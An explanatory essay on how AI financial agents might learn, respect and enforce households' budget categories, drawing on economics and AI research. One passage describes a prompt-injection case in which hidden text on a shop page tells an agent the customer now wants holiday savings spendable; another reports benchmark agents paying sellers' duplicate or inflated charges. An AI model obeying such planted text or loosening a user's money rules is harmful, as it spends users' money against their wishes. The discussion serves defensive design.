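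Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on judgement. Claude is supposed to consider what people ask for, the goals behind the request and the unstated standards they expect it to meet, which could include always using a particular card for groceries. Claude should care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. It should be especially careful before destructive actions, when stopping to ask is most likely to be worth the delay.

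Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is stricter about human control. THE Journal reported that it ranks human control above a model's autonomy and above finishing a task, and that it requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed it would stop at $80 of groceries if the limit was firm, even if it had not bought everything for dinner. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

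All three seem to favour something close to the bookkeeper's position on the holiday fund, in which the agent may bring up the $540 but the household decides. They differ more over unclear categories, where Anthropic's approach gives Claude more room to infer that a category matters. A rule against working around limits helps only once someone has established what the limit is.

Loyalty to the user is less secure, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let businesses that deploy their models restrict what the models help with. Anthropic doesn't let businesses turn Claude against users' basic interests, but a bank could plausibly limit it to questions about the bank's own products, which would keep it from suggesting a cheaper lender. Desai and Riedl argue that computer scientists' theory of agents lacks the fiduciary ideas of loyalty and conflict of interest, and that developers should add them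 when they train models to follow human values.

### Limits that the model can't change

A model may misinterpret a rule or fail to follow it, but it has much less room to break the rule if another system must approve the payment. Desai and Riedl emphasise the role of APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. An agent can request a purchase or transfer, but the shop's or bank's server can accept or reject it. A limit stored on that server still applies when the model makes a mistake.

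Meta's Muse works partly in this way. Stripe says the user approves the total for each purchase, and Muse never sees the underlying payment details. Muse can then pay with the user's saved payment method at more than a million businesses. Elsewhere, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card restricted to the approved purchase. If the household approved an $80 shop, the agent shouldn't be able to use that card for a second order.

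Checks like these can prevent some expensive surprises, because someone who sees the total before paying can refuse. Desai and Riedl cite a Washington Post columnist who let an OpenAI agent manage parts of his life in 2025 and found that it had spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

However, the card is tied to a purchase, not a budget, so it wouldn't block a $120 shop that the household had approved. To enforce the category, the wallet would need to read the virtual ledger and cap the card at $80, or at least show the remaining budget beside the total. Payment systems can make finer distinctions than that, as SNAP cards do when they pay for eligible food but not for soap in the same basket.

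Spending caps also do little to protect a savings goal. The household could give the agent read-only access to the holiday fund, or let it deposit money there but not withdraw it.

To avoid the Kenyan Lockbox's inflexibility, the household should be able to change a hard limit quickly, through a screen that the agent can't operate. This would stop the agent from overriding the category, but a hungry household member could still raise the grocery limit.

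## How could an agent learn which categories matter to a user?

An agent can learn a lot from spending records about which categories a user keeps and how strictly. To find out whether the user would still want a category after seeing how much money it costs them, the agent has to ask, and then interpret the answer.

The example household's holiday fund shows why these are separate things to learn. Account statements might show that the household never spends the $3,000 on anything but holidays, so the category exists. They might also show that it left the fund alone in months when the card charged $55 in interest, so the category binds firmly. But they wouldn't show whether the household is proud of its discipline or hasn't thought about the fund since opening it.

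### Finding categories that nobody has declared

An agent can start with account names and saved budgets, but these miss the categories that people keep in their heads. Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting*, show how to search for hidden accounts using only prices and purchases. They start from the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), economists' usual test of whether someone's purchases could all come from one fixed set of preferences.

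Suppose a household buys the following.

| | Month 1 price | Month 1 quantity | Month 2 price | Month 2 quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of groceries | $10 | 2 | $20 | 4 |
| Restaurant meal | $20 | 4 | $10 | 2 |
| Theatre ticket | $20 | 1 | $20 | 1 |
| Total spent | | $120 | | $120 |

At month 1's prices, the month 2 basket would have cost $100. The household could have afforded it with $20 to spare but chose the month 1 basket, so it must have preferred that one. But at month 2's prices, the month 1 basket would also have cost $100, and the household chose the month 2 basket. Unless its tastes changed, no single set of preferences explains both choices.

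The general test catches contradictions like this over any number of months. The purchases pass if there are numbers U (the value of each month's basket) and λ (the value of an extra dollar that month, which must be positive) such that, for every pair of months s and t,

U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (extra cost of basket s at month t's prices).

In this example, both times the household chose a basket, the other one would have cost $20 less, so the extra cost is −$20 each time. Each basket would therefore have to be worth less than the other, which is impossible.

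Now suppose the household keeps groceries in one account and going out in another, and doesn't move money between them. In month 1 it had put only $20 into groceries, so it couldn't have bought month 2's four bags, and not buying them says nothing about its preferences. To allow for this, Blow and Crawford give each account its own λ:

U(s) ≤ U(t) + the sum, over all accounts, of λ(t, account) × (extra cost of basket s in that account).

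At month 1's prices, the month 2 basket would have cost $20 more in groceries and $40 less in going out. At month 2's prices, the month 1 basket would have cost $40 less in groceries and $20 more in going out. Many positive numbers now satisfy both inequalities, so hidden accounts can explain purchases that ordinary preferences can't.

An agent wouldn't know the user's grouping in advance, so it would have to try every possible one. Three goods can be grouped in five ways. Putting all three together fails, and so does pairing groceries with restaurant meals, because the contradiction is between those two. Separating them works, whether the theatre ticket is grouped with groceries or with restaurant meals. Giving each good its own account also works, but the agent learns nothing from it.

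Only groupings between the two extremes of one account for everything and one account per good can be both wrong and informative. With a single account, there is one λ, money can move freely between all goods, and the test reduces to GARP. With one account per good, the household spends its restaurant budget on restaurant meals and its theatre budget on tickets, so the budgets can explain any quantities it buys and no purchase could contradict the grouping.

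Ten goods can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twelve in more than 4.2 million. When a computer can check every grouping, Blow and Crawford suggest choosing the one that fits and has the smallest "Selten area", roughly the share of possible purchases that it would have allowed. This favours the grouping that the user's purchases could most easily have contradicted. When there are too many to check, the computer can start from one grouping, move a single good at a time, and keep each move if the new grouping fits and has a smaller area. This can miss the best grouping, but a sensible starting point helps the computer avoid groupings that fit by accident and combine unrelated goods. An agent could start from the budget in the user's app, or from the tree of broad and narrow categories described earlier.

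Blow and Crawford offer a theory and a procedure, but haven't yet tried them on real households. To use them, an agent would need months of itemised purchases during which prices moved. It would also need to know the user's budgeting period, because the test assumes that accounts balance over the same period as the data, and someone paid weekly may budget for food by the week and clothes by the month. A fully rational household can also pass the test if it values food and going out separately and divides its money between them as well as it could. Blow and Crawford give stricter tests for that case, which also check how the household divides its money between accounts. A household that passes them may be no worse off for having categories.

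### Measuring how firmly a category binds

The λs give a first measure of firmness. If they are equal, a dollar is worth the same in every account, so the household has no reason to move money and its categories aren't constraining its spending. The further apart the λs are, the more the household gives up by keeping to its categories. In the example, the inequalities imply that in at least one of the two months, a dollar in the tighter account was worth at least twice as much as a dollar in the other.

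For money that arrives with a label, such as the British Winter Fuel Payment, Blow and Crawford use a separate multiplier, μ. They assume that the household feels bound to spend at least the labelled sum on the labelled goods. Suppose it receives $200 for heating and would otherwise have spent $150 on it. It spends exactly $200, and the last dollar of heating is worth only 80 cents' worth of other things to it. The label's force, μ, is then 20% of the value of an ordinary dollar. (The paper's inequality adds μ to the value of a dollar, but for a minimum spend it should be subtracted, since the household is buying more heating than it would otherwise choose.)

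If the household would have spent $250 on heating anyway, μ is zero and the label has no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the food-benefit evidence, where the benefit raised food spending far more than cash would have, even though nearly all households spent more on food than the benefit provided. An agent that relied on μ would conclude that the label had no effect on those households. It would do better to compare what the user does with an extra labelled dollar and with an extra unlabelled one, although a single household may give it few chances to do this.

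Pretnar and colleagues estimated hidden budgets from the weekly spending of low-income customers who used prepaid cards from a large North American bank. Their model allowed people to differ in how freely they moved money between categories. They found a continuum, from people who moved money almost freely to people who were heavily constrained. This difference was unrelated to income or savings rate, so an agent can't guess how strict a user is from how much they earn or save.

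Their simulations also suggest that a wrong guess could do harm. If people could revise all their budgets every week, some would save more, but many would use the revisions to justify spending more, and a few would end up in debt. Budget alerts might also backfire, because people who dislike going over a limit can raise it instead. This comes from a model of behaviour, not a trial of alerts, but an agent should probably find out what a limit is for before sending warnings about it.

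### Why behaviour can't reveal what a user endorses

An agent can't tell from behaviour alone, even with a perfect record of it, whether a category is a preference or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces them.

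Applied to a holiday fund that nobody touches, all of these explanations fit:

- the household wants the fund left alone and acts accordingly;
- it wants to pay less interest but never thinks of using the fund;
- it wants nothing in particular and leaves money where it is out of habit;
- it wants the fund gone and reliably does the opposite of what it wants.

The last explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help the agent choose correctly. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. "Wants nothing and just does this" is about as short as an explanation can be. "Wants the opposite and always fails" is barely longer than the sensible version it reverses. An explanation that most people would accept is long, because it has to specify how strong each bias is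 and when it operates. So preferring simpler explanations may lead the agent away from the true one.

More data doesn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the agent can predict everything the person will do. The agent needs what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. But asking the user to supply them isn't a complete solution. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

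Economists face a version of the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone can't reveal both what people want and what they believe, but they can reveal beliefs when the goal is known, as when a player serves to win a game. The goal is also known in some money decisions. Nobody wants to pay a late fee for nothing, so a user who keeps paying avoidable ones is probably inattentive, and an agent might suspect that the same person has overlooked the cost of the holiday fund.

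### Building likely mistakes into the model

One way to supply the assumptions is to list the mistakes people are likely to make and work out which best explains their choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation. It modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth, for example, 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 feels like $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days ($3.44) to $100 in 30 days ($3.23), so they plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

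In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A program that assumed people act on their preferences, apart from random error, would have trouble explaining Beth's detour. Evans and colleagues' program can infer that she is avoiding temptation, or that she is heading for a noodle bar she wrongly thinks is open. The holiday fund could also be a way to avoid temptation, with the $540 as its cost.

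Another test gave the program three trips in which one person chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that this person really preferred the café, while a version that didn't account for temptation favoured doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% judged that the person preferred the café, which is too close to half to show much about what people in general would infer. Still, the program shows that an agent needn't assume users most value what they choose most often.

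The weakness is that someone has to list each mistake. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from data, but they still had to assume either that people are close to rational or that the program knows what people want in some of the tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong one, but their neural network imitated human planning so imprecisely that the errors outweighed the gain. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know.

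Attention is the likeliest missing item for a user who leaves money idle. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a choice between two options as

log-odds of choosing an option = η + β × Δ,

where Δ is how much better the option would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the person pays, and η is a pull towards the default. When β is near zero, the choice says almost nothing about Δ. Someone may choose evenly between two options because they are about equally good or because the difference is hard to see, and choices alone can't separate the two. The number of choices needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many observations.

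Few people decide what to do with a holiday fund more than once or twice a year, so an agent that only watches may never learn whether the fund matters to the user. It has to raise β by showing the user the cost. Xing also found that response times can provide information that choices don't, so an instant "no" may mean something different from a "no" after ten minutes of looking at the figures.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that a user who misperceives results in a fixed way can behave exactly like a user who sees results accurately but whose options pay off differently. For confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, an observer can tell the two apart by making the favoured option fail several times in a row. A user who sees the failures accurately gives the option up, while a biased user carries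 on. This test doesn't work for every kind of bias, and an agent shouldn't sabotage a user's savings to run it. Showing the user a true cost is a much gentler intervention, but the proofs don't cover it.

### What the agent learns when a user declines

Suppose the agent shows the household what the holiday fund costs and offers to use it to pay off the credit card, and the household declines. The agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much this answer should change its view. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

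The agent starts with three explanations for the untouched fund: the household may not have noticed the cost (inattention), may be using the fund to restrain itself (commitment), or may need the cash within reach. For each, the agent estimates how likely the household would be to accept the offer. If the household declines, the agent multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the chance of declining under that explanation, then divides each result by their total, 0.5775.

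| Explanation | Before asking | Chance of accepting | Chance of declining | Before × declining | After they decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0800 | 0.14 |
| Commitment | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.2975 | 0.52 |
| Need for cash | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.2000 | 0.35 |

Inattention was the leading explanation and is now the least likely. The probability of commitment is only 0.52, but the agent doesn't need to be sure of it to leave the fund alone, because the probability that the household has one of the two reasons it would probably stand by has risen from 0.60 to 0.86. If the household had accepted, the probability of inattention would have risen to 0.76.

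The agent could separate the remaining explanations by offering to use only $2,000 and leave $1,000 in cash. Suppose someone who needs cash would accept this offer with probability 0.70, someone restraining themselves with probability 0.15, and someone inattentive with probability 0.50. If the household accepts, the probability that it needs cash rises to 0.62. If it declines again, the probability that it is restraining itself rises to 0.72, and the agent should probably stop making offers and protect the fund.

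The result depends on whether the household read the notice. If there is a 50% chance that it dismissed the notice unread, declining is weaker evidence, and the probability of inattention falls only to 0.30. The bank notices in Australia barely changed what customers repaid, which suggests that some notices do go unread. An agent would learn more from a reply to a direct question than from a dismissed notice.

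The agent also can't use this calculation to discover an explanation that isn't in the table. If the parents promised the children a holiday, the agent will count their refusal as evidence for commitment or a need for cash, and may suggest a lower card limit that doesn't help them keep the promise. The acceptance probabilities are the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an agent can't avoid. Asking "What is this money for?" is an easy way to find out whether the list of explanations is wrong.

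### Asking at the start, and asking when it matters

Asking when the user creates a category saves a lot of inference later. A few plain questions would cover most of what an agent needs:

- What is this money for, and does anyone else have a say in it?
- If it runs short, should I stop, ask you, or go over and tell you?
- What would be a good enough reason to use it for something else?
- When should I check this with you again?

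An agent that asks questions before acting but can't learn from corrections afterwards can do badly when a user's tastes change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on simulated users whose tastes changed partway through. In household tasks such as fetching a favourite drink, it succeeded 54.1% of the time before the change and 35.7% after a chance to adapt, which was worse than the 44.8% for an agent with no memory. Its notes about each user showed no uncertainty, so it had no reason to ask. In a shopping task it did adapt, though less well than agents that learned from corrections. An agent that both asked beforehand and learned from corrections had the highest success rate in every test.

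But each question takes some of the user's attention. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to ask. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out now, and how well its best action would turn out on average if it had the answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of the interruption. Here is the rule applied to the example household, again with invented probabilities.

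| | $40 over the grocery budget | $3,000 holiday fund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's best guess | Buy the food | Leave the fund alone |
| Chance that the guess is wrong | 30% | 40% |
| Cost to the household if it is wrong | $6 | $540 |
| Most that an answer could be worth | $1.80 | $216 |

If an interruption takes $2 worth of the household's time and patience, the agent should buy the groceries without asking but ask about the fund. This assumes the household hasn't told it to stop at $600, since an agent with an instruction doesn't need to guess. Under the same rule, asking again is pointless once the household has given a considered answer, because the agent can already predict the reply.

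Sometimes it is better for an agent to act and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When corrections were easy, asking often had no estimated benefit. In household planning tasks with simulated users, the system satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. For a financial agent, this favours moving $40 between two ledger entries and then telling the user, but asking before paying $3,000 to a card, because the user can't easily get that money back.

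Capping the number of questions also works fairly well. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks and found that limiting them to one to three questions cut the burden on users by 36% to 73%, while the models kept 86% to 94% of their task score. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%. A financial agent could save small questions for a monthly review and interrupt the user only for something large or urgent.

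### Turning corrections into rules

When a user says, "Don't put food on the blue card," the agent learns what it might only have guessed from months of account statements. Acting on that instruction turns out to be harder. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected real cases in which people had corrected a coding agent, and tested six models on new tasks where the same corrections applied.

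| What the models had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No record of the corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory system (Mem0) that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
| Every rule, written out in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, in plain language | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope and a check on the result | 70.1% |

Models sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. Checking the result helped more than choosing the right rules to show the model. Zhou and colleagues' full system, which learns such rules by itself, had the lowest violation rate in all six main comparisons, but that rate still ranged from 13% to 69%. Rules about money should be easier to check than most, because a few lines of ordinary code can check which card a payment uses before it goes out.

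An agent must judge when a preference applies as well as follow it. "Not the blue card today" shouldn't become a permanent rule, so Zhou and colleagues' system stores a correction as a lasting rule only if the user's own words support one. If the meaning stays unclear, the system leaves the rule inactive. An agent can also apply a preference to the wrong tasks. For example, it could buy the cheapest travel insurance for a user who likes cheap groceries. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that remembered traits such as cost-consciousness changed what agents did in tasks where the traits didn't apply, in all eight models they tested.

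Learning from corrections is also limited because people can correct only what they notice. The simulated users in Liang and colleagues' tests objected whenever the agent got something wrong, but a real user may never see that $40 moved from the restaurant budget. An agent therefore shouldn't count silence as approval unless it has clearly reported what it did.

### Letting inferred rules expire

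People seldom announce that a category has lost its purpose. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when something a user says makes an older memory out of date without contradicting it. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. In each of 400 such cases, the test checks whether the model knows that the old fact no longer holds, whether it avoids being misled by a question that assumes the fact is still true, and whether it changes its behaviour unprompted. The best model tested that spring got 55.2% right. Newer models may do better, but the same problem could easily arise with money. If the household mentions that a baby is due in July, an agent should consider whether the July holiday is still planned before it makes another transfer to the fund.

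An expiry date makes the agent less dependent on noticing when a rule is out of date. A rule that the agent inferred could lapse after a few months, or after the event it was for, unless the user confirms it. A rule that the user stated should stay in force until they change it, perhaps with a yearly reminder, because quietly dropping someone's own limit would be an override. The agent therefore has to remember where each rule came from. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each preference as a belief with its evidence, scope and status, and it outperformed other memory systems on two tests of personalisation. For the example household, the records might look like this.

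| Belief | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 for groceries is a ceiling | The user said so in March | Groceries, each month | Stated; remind them next March |
| Food goes on the blue card | Eleven months of statements | Food shops only | Inferred; confirm within three months |
| The holiday fund restrains card spending | Declined to use it for the card | This fund only | Inferred, 0.52; expires after the July trip |

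Outsiders could also tamper with a record like this. *CAPTURE* (2026) points out that a changed preference in an agent's memory may come from the user or from text that an outsider planted in a web page or shared document. For example, a shop's page could contain a hidden line saying that the customer now wants holiday money available for purchases. An agent should therefore ask the user to confirm, on a screen that outside text can't reach, before it loosens any rule about money. A false rule that makes the agent stricter is usually less dangerous, though it could still block an urgent payment.

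### When two people share the money

A pattern that looks like one person's mental accounting may be two people dividing the work. Blow and Crawford note that if each member of a household buys certain kinds of goods, their joint purchases have the same structure as separate accounts. One partner might buy the food while the other pays for the children's clothes. If the agent moved $40 from clothes to food, it would take money from one partner and give it to the other. The agent couldn't tell from the statements alone whether the categories reflected one person's mental accounts or two people's shares of the spending.

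When an agent serves a couple, it needs to record which partner holds each belief about their budget. One partner's approval of a $120 shop is evidence only about that partner. If one calls $600 a ceiling and the other calls it a rough guide, setting the limit at $650 would match neither view. For money that both have agreed to share, the agent could keep to the stricter reading until they settle it, because they can still spend the money tomorrow. It shouldn't apply one partner's stricter view to the other's own money, because one of them could then use the agent to control the other.

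Privacy is harder to handle when partners share an agent. One partner may tell the agent that the holiday fund exists to stop the other from overspending on the credit card. The agent needs this information to leave the fund alone, but repeating it could start an argument, and hiding it from the other partner, who also relies on the agent, could breach their trust. Before either partner answers any questions, the agent should tell both what it will share and what it will keep private.

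## What do current AI models do when categories and efficiency conflict?

No published study appears to have tested what an AI agent does with a user's money when the user has both a holiday fund and high-interest credit card debt. The most relevant research suggests that current models follow a clearly stated preference closely, sometimes more closely than the user would want, but that adding one line to their instructions can lead them to disregard it. Applying these findings to budget categories requires some inference.

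The closest test of agents that actually pay for things measures waste. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models spend a client's money on data and services. On 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, three models passed 79 without a payment or budget error. But nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once, usually by paying a repeat charge or a quote above the list price. Chen and colleagues estimate that the models wasted between $21 (Claude Fable 5.2) and $71 (GPT-6 Luna) of every $100.

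The abstract describes a budget but no categories within it, so a high score is not evidence that a model would protect a holiday fund. The traps can still cause overspending within a category. If a shop charges the example household twice for $80 of groceries and the agent pays both times, the household is $80 over its grocery budget, even though the agent chose the right amount of food.

Chen and colleagues tested models from late 2026. Much of the other evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.2, so it may not apply to the models people use now.

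### Do models keep mental accounts of their own?

At least one older model, GPT-4o, showed a human-like mental accounting bias on a classic test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using a version of the lost theatre ticket problem for mental accounting. A score of 0 meant the irrelevant detail made no difference, and 1 meant the strongest possible bias in the human direction. GPT-4o scored 0.74 on mental accounting, higher than its scores for loss aversion (0.62) and anchoring (0.60).

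But the models resembled people inconsistently. In *Can LLMs Mimic Human-Like Mental Accounting and Behavioral Biases?* (2024), Leng found that models showed loss aversion in Spanish and French but not in English or Chinese. Two partners who wrote to a model in different languages might therefore have got different reactions to the same $40 overspend.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 models from four companies 16 questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. Larger and newer models gave more correct answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 matched it on one. Bini and colleagues suspect this comes partly from training on human feedback.

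They illustrate their method with a problem close to mental accounting. Suppose someone gives you $1,000, and you can then either take another $500 or flip a coin for $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. Now suppose you get $2,000 first, and must either lose $500 or flip a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing. Most people flip the coin. But in both cases the choice is between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. People choose differently because they ignore the first payment, much as a household ignores its savings when it worries about being $40 over budget.

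At least nine of the 16 questions are about risk, extrapolation or overconfidence, so the results are only indirect evidence about budgets. All 12 models are also out of date.

In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models*, Yee and Sharma found that models were less biased than people on most measures. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models. Loss aversion in people is typically about 2.25, meaning that a $40 loss hurts as much as a $90 gain pleases. In the models it ranged from 1.12 to 1.90, so the matching gain would be between about $45 and $76. This is compatible with Bini and colleagues' finding, because a model can be biased in the same direction as people but less strongly.

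*Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) is the newest direct test. It tested six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on two mental accounting problems, running each problem ten times per model. In one, the models had to say what it costs you to drink a bottle of wine that you bought for $20 and that would now sell for $75. An economist would say $75, because you could have sold the bottle for that much. In the original study, 20% of people chose that answer, while 30% said it cost nothing and 25% felt they had saved $55. The models chose $75 in 97% of their answers.

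The models did much worse on the other problem. Tom's shop bought copies of a book for $20 each and sold them for $44. A year later, after 10% inflation, Joe's shop bought the same book for $22 and sold it for $45. Tom's profit was larger in dollars, and 87% of people said he made the better deal, as did 77% of the models' answers. Ciganovic and colleagues count this as the human error of judging by nominal profit.

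Some of the models' answers named the money illusion, and a few cited the original study. A model trained on text about the wine bottle problem may do well on it but be less consistent about a household's accounts, which no textbook discusses.

More thinking time doesn't seem to remove biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management decisions that covered six biases, but not mental accounting. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and reasoning for longer did not reliably reduce bias. Only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, went in the same direction as it does in people. Telling the model to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested it, though five are too few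 to be sure of the effect.

Models may also treat windfalls differently than people do. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) describes a simulated town in which 20 of 100 AI agents, chosen at random, received 5,000 Nepalese rupees. The recipients spent about 3% to 4% of the money, an amount too small to distinguish from zero, whereas people typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall like this. This looks like the opposite of splurging with a windfall, but we would need to know whether the agents spent their ordinary income more freely before calling it mental accounting.

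### Why a model's own bias differs from respect for the user's categories

A model that doesn't use mental accounting itself can still respect its users' mental accounting. It may correctly calculate that a household could pay off its credit card with its holiday fund, but leave the fund alone because the household asked it to. Human financial advisers often do the same.

The reverse is possible too. A model with human-like biases might apply categories that the household has never used. If it treats tax refunds as a bonus, it may suggest a weekend away to someone who thinks of a refund as ordinary pay that arrived late. The household would then be dealing with the model's mental accounting as well as its own. (Such a model might be better at predicting that the household will mind losing the holiday fund, which would be useful if the agent acted on the prediction.)

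Removing a model's biases won't necessarily make it a better agent. Bini and colleagues found that models gave modestly more rational answers when told to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility, but adding further useful information to the instruction did not reliably reduce bias. A developer might give a financial agent the same instruction to prevent silly mistakes. But the instruction doesn't specify whose goals the agent should pursue, so an agent that follows it could become quicker to treat the user's holiday fund as a mistake.

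When Yee and Sharma gave a model a behavioural profile, its answers moved towards the human pattern, which suggests that a developer could describe the household to the agent instead of describing an ideal investor. The description would have to be specific, because an agent can't tell from "loss-averse" whether the household is averse to paying $540 in interest or to having an empty holiday fund.

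### What models tell people to do with their money

Models' advice leans towards saving. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a sample of Americans to write the prompts they would use to get advice on spending and investing, and kept 952 sets of answers. They then simulated whole lifetimes in which people followed GPT-5.2's yearly advice. Almost everyone in the simulation had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, which is far from true of real Americans, and nearly everyone owned shares through diversified funds.

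Economists would approve of most of this. But GPT-5.2 also relied on rules of thumb, such as round numbers and fixed withdrawal rates in retirement. It recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss even to people with plenty of savings, and advised retirees to spend too little of what they had. In economic theory, savings exist partly to cover periods of low income, so a household with savings should cut back less.

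The pattern resembles a division Thaler described, in which people readily spend income but treat wealth as off limits. It could just as well come from the many books and websites that tell people to cut spending first. If someone in the example household lost their job, a model that follows this pattern might leave the holiday fund alone and shrink the grocery budget, although many families would prefer the opposite.

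Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results from GPT-5.6 Terra, a later model, and from Gemini 3 Flash. The recommended spending was smoother when a more structured prompt gave full details and mentioned life-cycle planning. So part of the problem is what people write in their prompts, and a user who never mentions a fund can hardly expect advice that fits it. The study didn't cover credit management, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would have used the holiday fund to pay off the card.

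Models can also change what people believe about money when instructed to. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, had people rate ten common misconceptions from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), then had some of them discuss with GPT-4o the one they believed most. In the second of the three experiments, some people talked to a version instructed to change their minds. Others wrote down their own reasons, did an unrelated task, or talked to a version that was supposed to discuss the belief neutrally.

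| What people did | Change in belief compared with the unrelated task | Share whose belief grew stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a model told to persuade them | 49 points weaker | about 8% |
| Talked to a model told only to discuss | No clear change | about 28% |
| Wrote down their own reasons | No clear change | about 20% |
| Did an unrelated task | | about 11% |

The 49 points may be somewhat too high, because Ross and colleagues kept only the 76% of people in the persuasion group who exchanged enough relevant messages, compared with at least 95% of people in each of the other groups. They also measured beliefs, not what people did with their money.

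All ten misconceptions were about investing, not budget categories. The closest was the belief that shares that pay dividends are better to buy. A company that pays out $1 a share is worth roughly $1 a share less afterwards, so an investor who needs cash could sell some shares instead. People still prefer dividends partly because they think of them as income they may spend and of the shares as capital they mustn't touch.

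The experiment suggests that if an agent neutrally asks the household to explain its holiday fund and responds politely to any answer, the household may become more attached to the fund. That does no harm if the fund is a promise to the children, but if the household keeps it only because it has misunderstood the card's interest rate, the conversation could make a $540 mistake harder to fix.

The researchers told the model what to argue and gave it the reasons. When they simply asked GPT-4o whether it agreed with the ten statements, its answers were inconsistent, and on average it agreed with several of the misconceptions. The risk is that a model told to talk people out of holiday funds might be just as convincing to a family with good reason to keep one.

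### When a stated preference might be wrong

In a national American survey, 41% of households gave a different answer about how much investment risk they would take when the same person was asked again two years later. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used these answers to audit seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They gave each model the profiles of 800 real households, changed only the answer about risk, and asked what share of the household's financial assets to hold in stocks.

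The models followed the client's answer very closely. When the answer changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with only 0.6 to 4.2 points between two runs of an identical prompt.

Whether they followed it too closely depends on how much of the change was noise. Classical test theory, a branch of statistics, says that a change in someone's answer should count for only

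(ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

of its face value. Here ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and income explain. In the survey ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, so a change should count for (0.47 − 0.21) / 0.79, or about a third. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this correction would. The estimate assumes that all the changes were noise, and some were probably real, since the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys.

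The researchers then added one line to the prompt saying that answers to this question are not very reliable. The advice became steadier, but the average recommended stock allocation for clients who had refused to take any financial risk rose from 4% to 22%.

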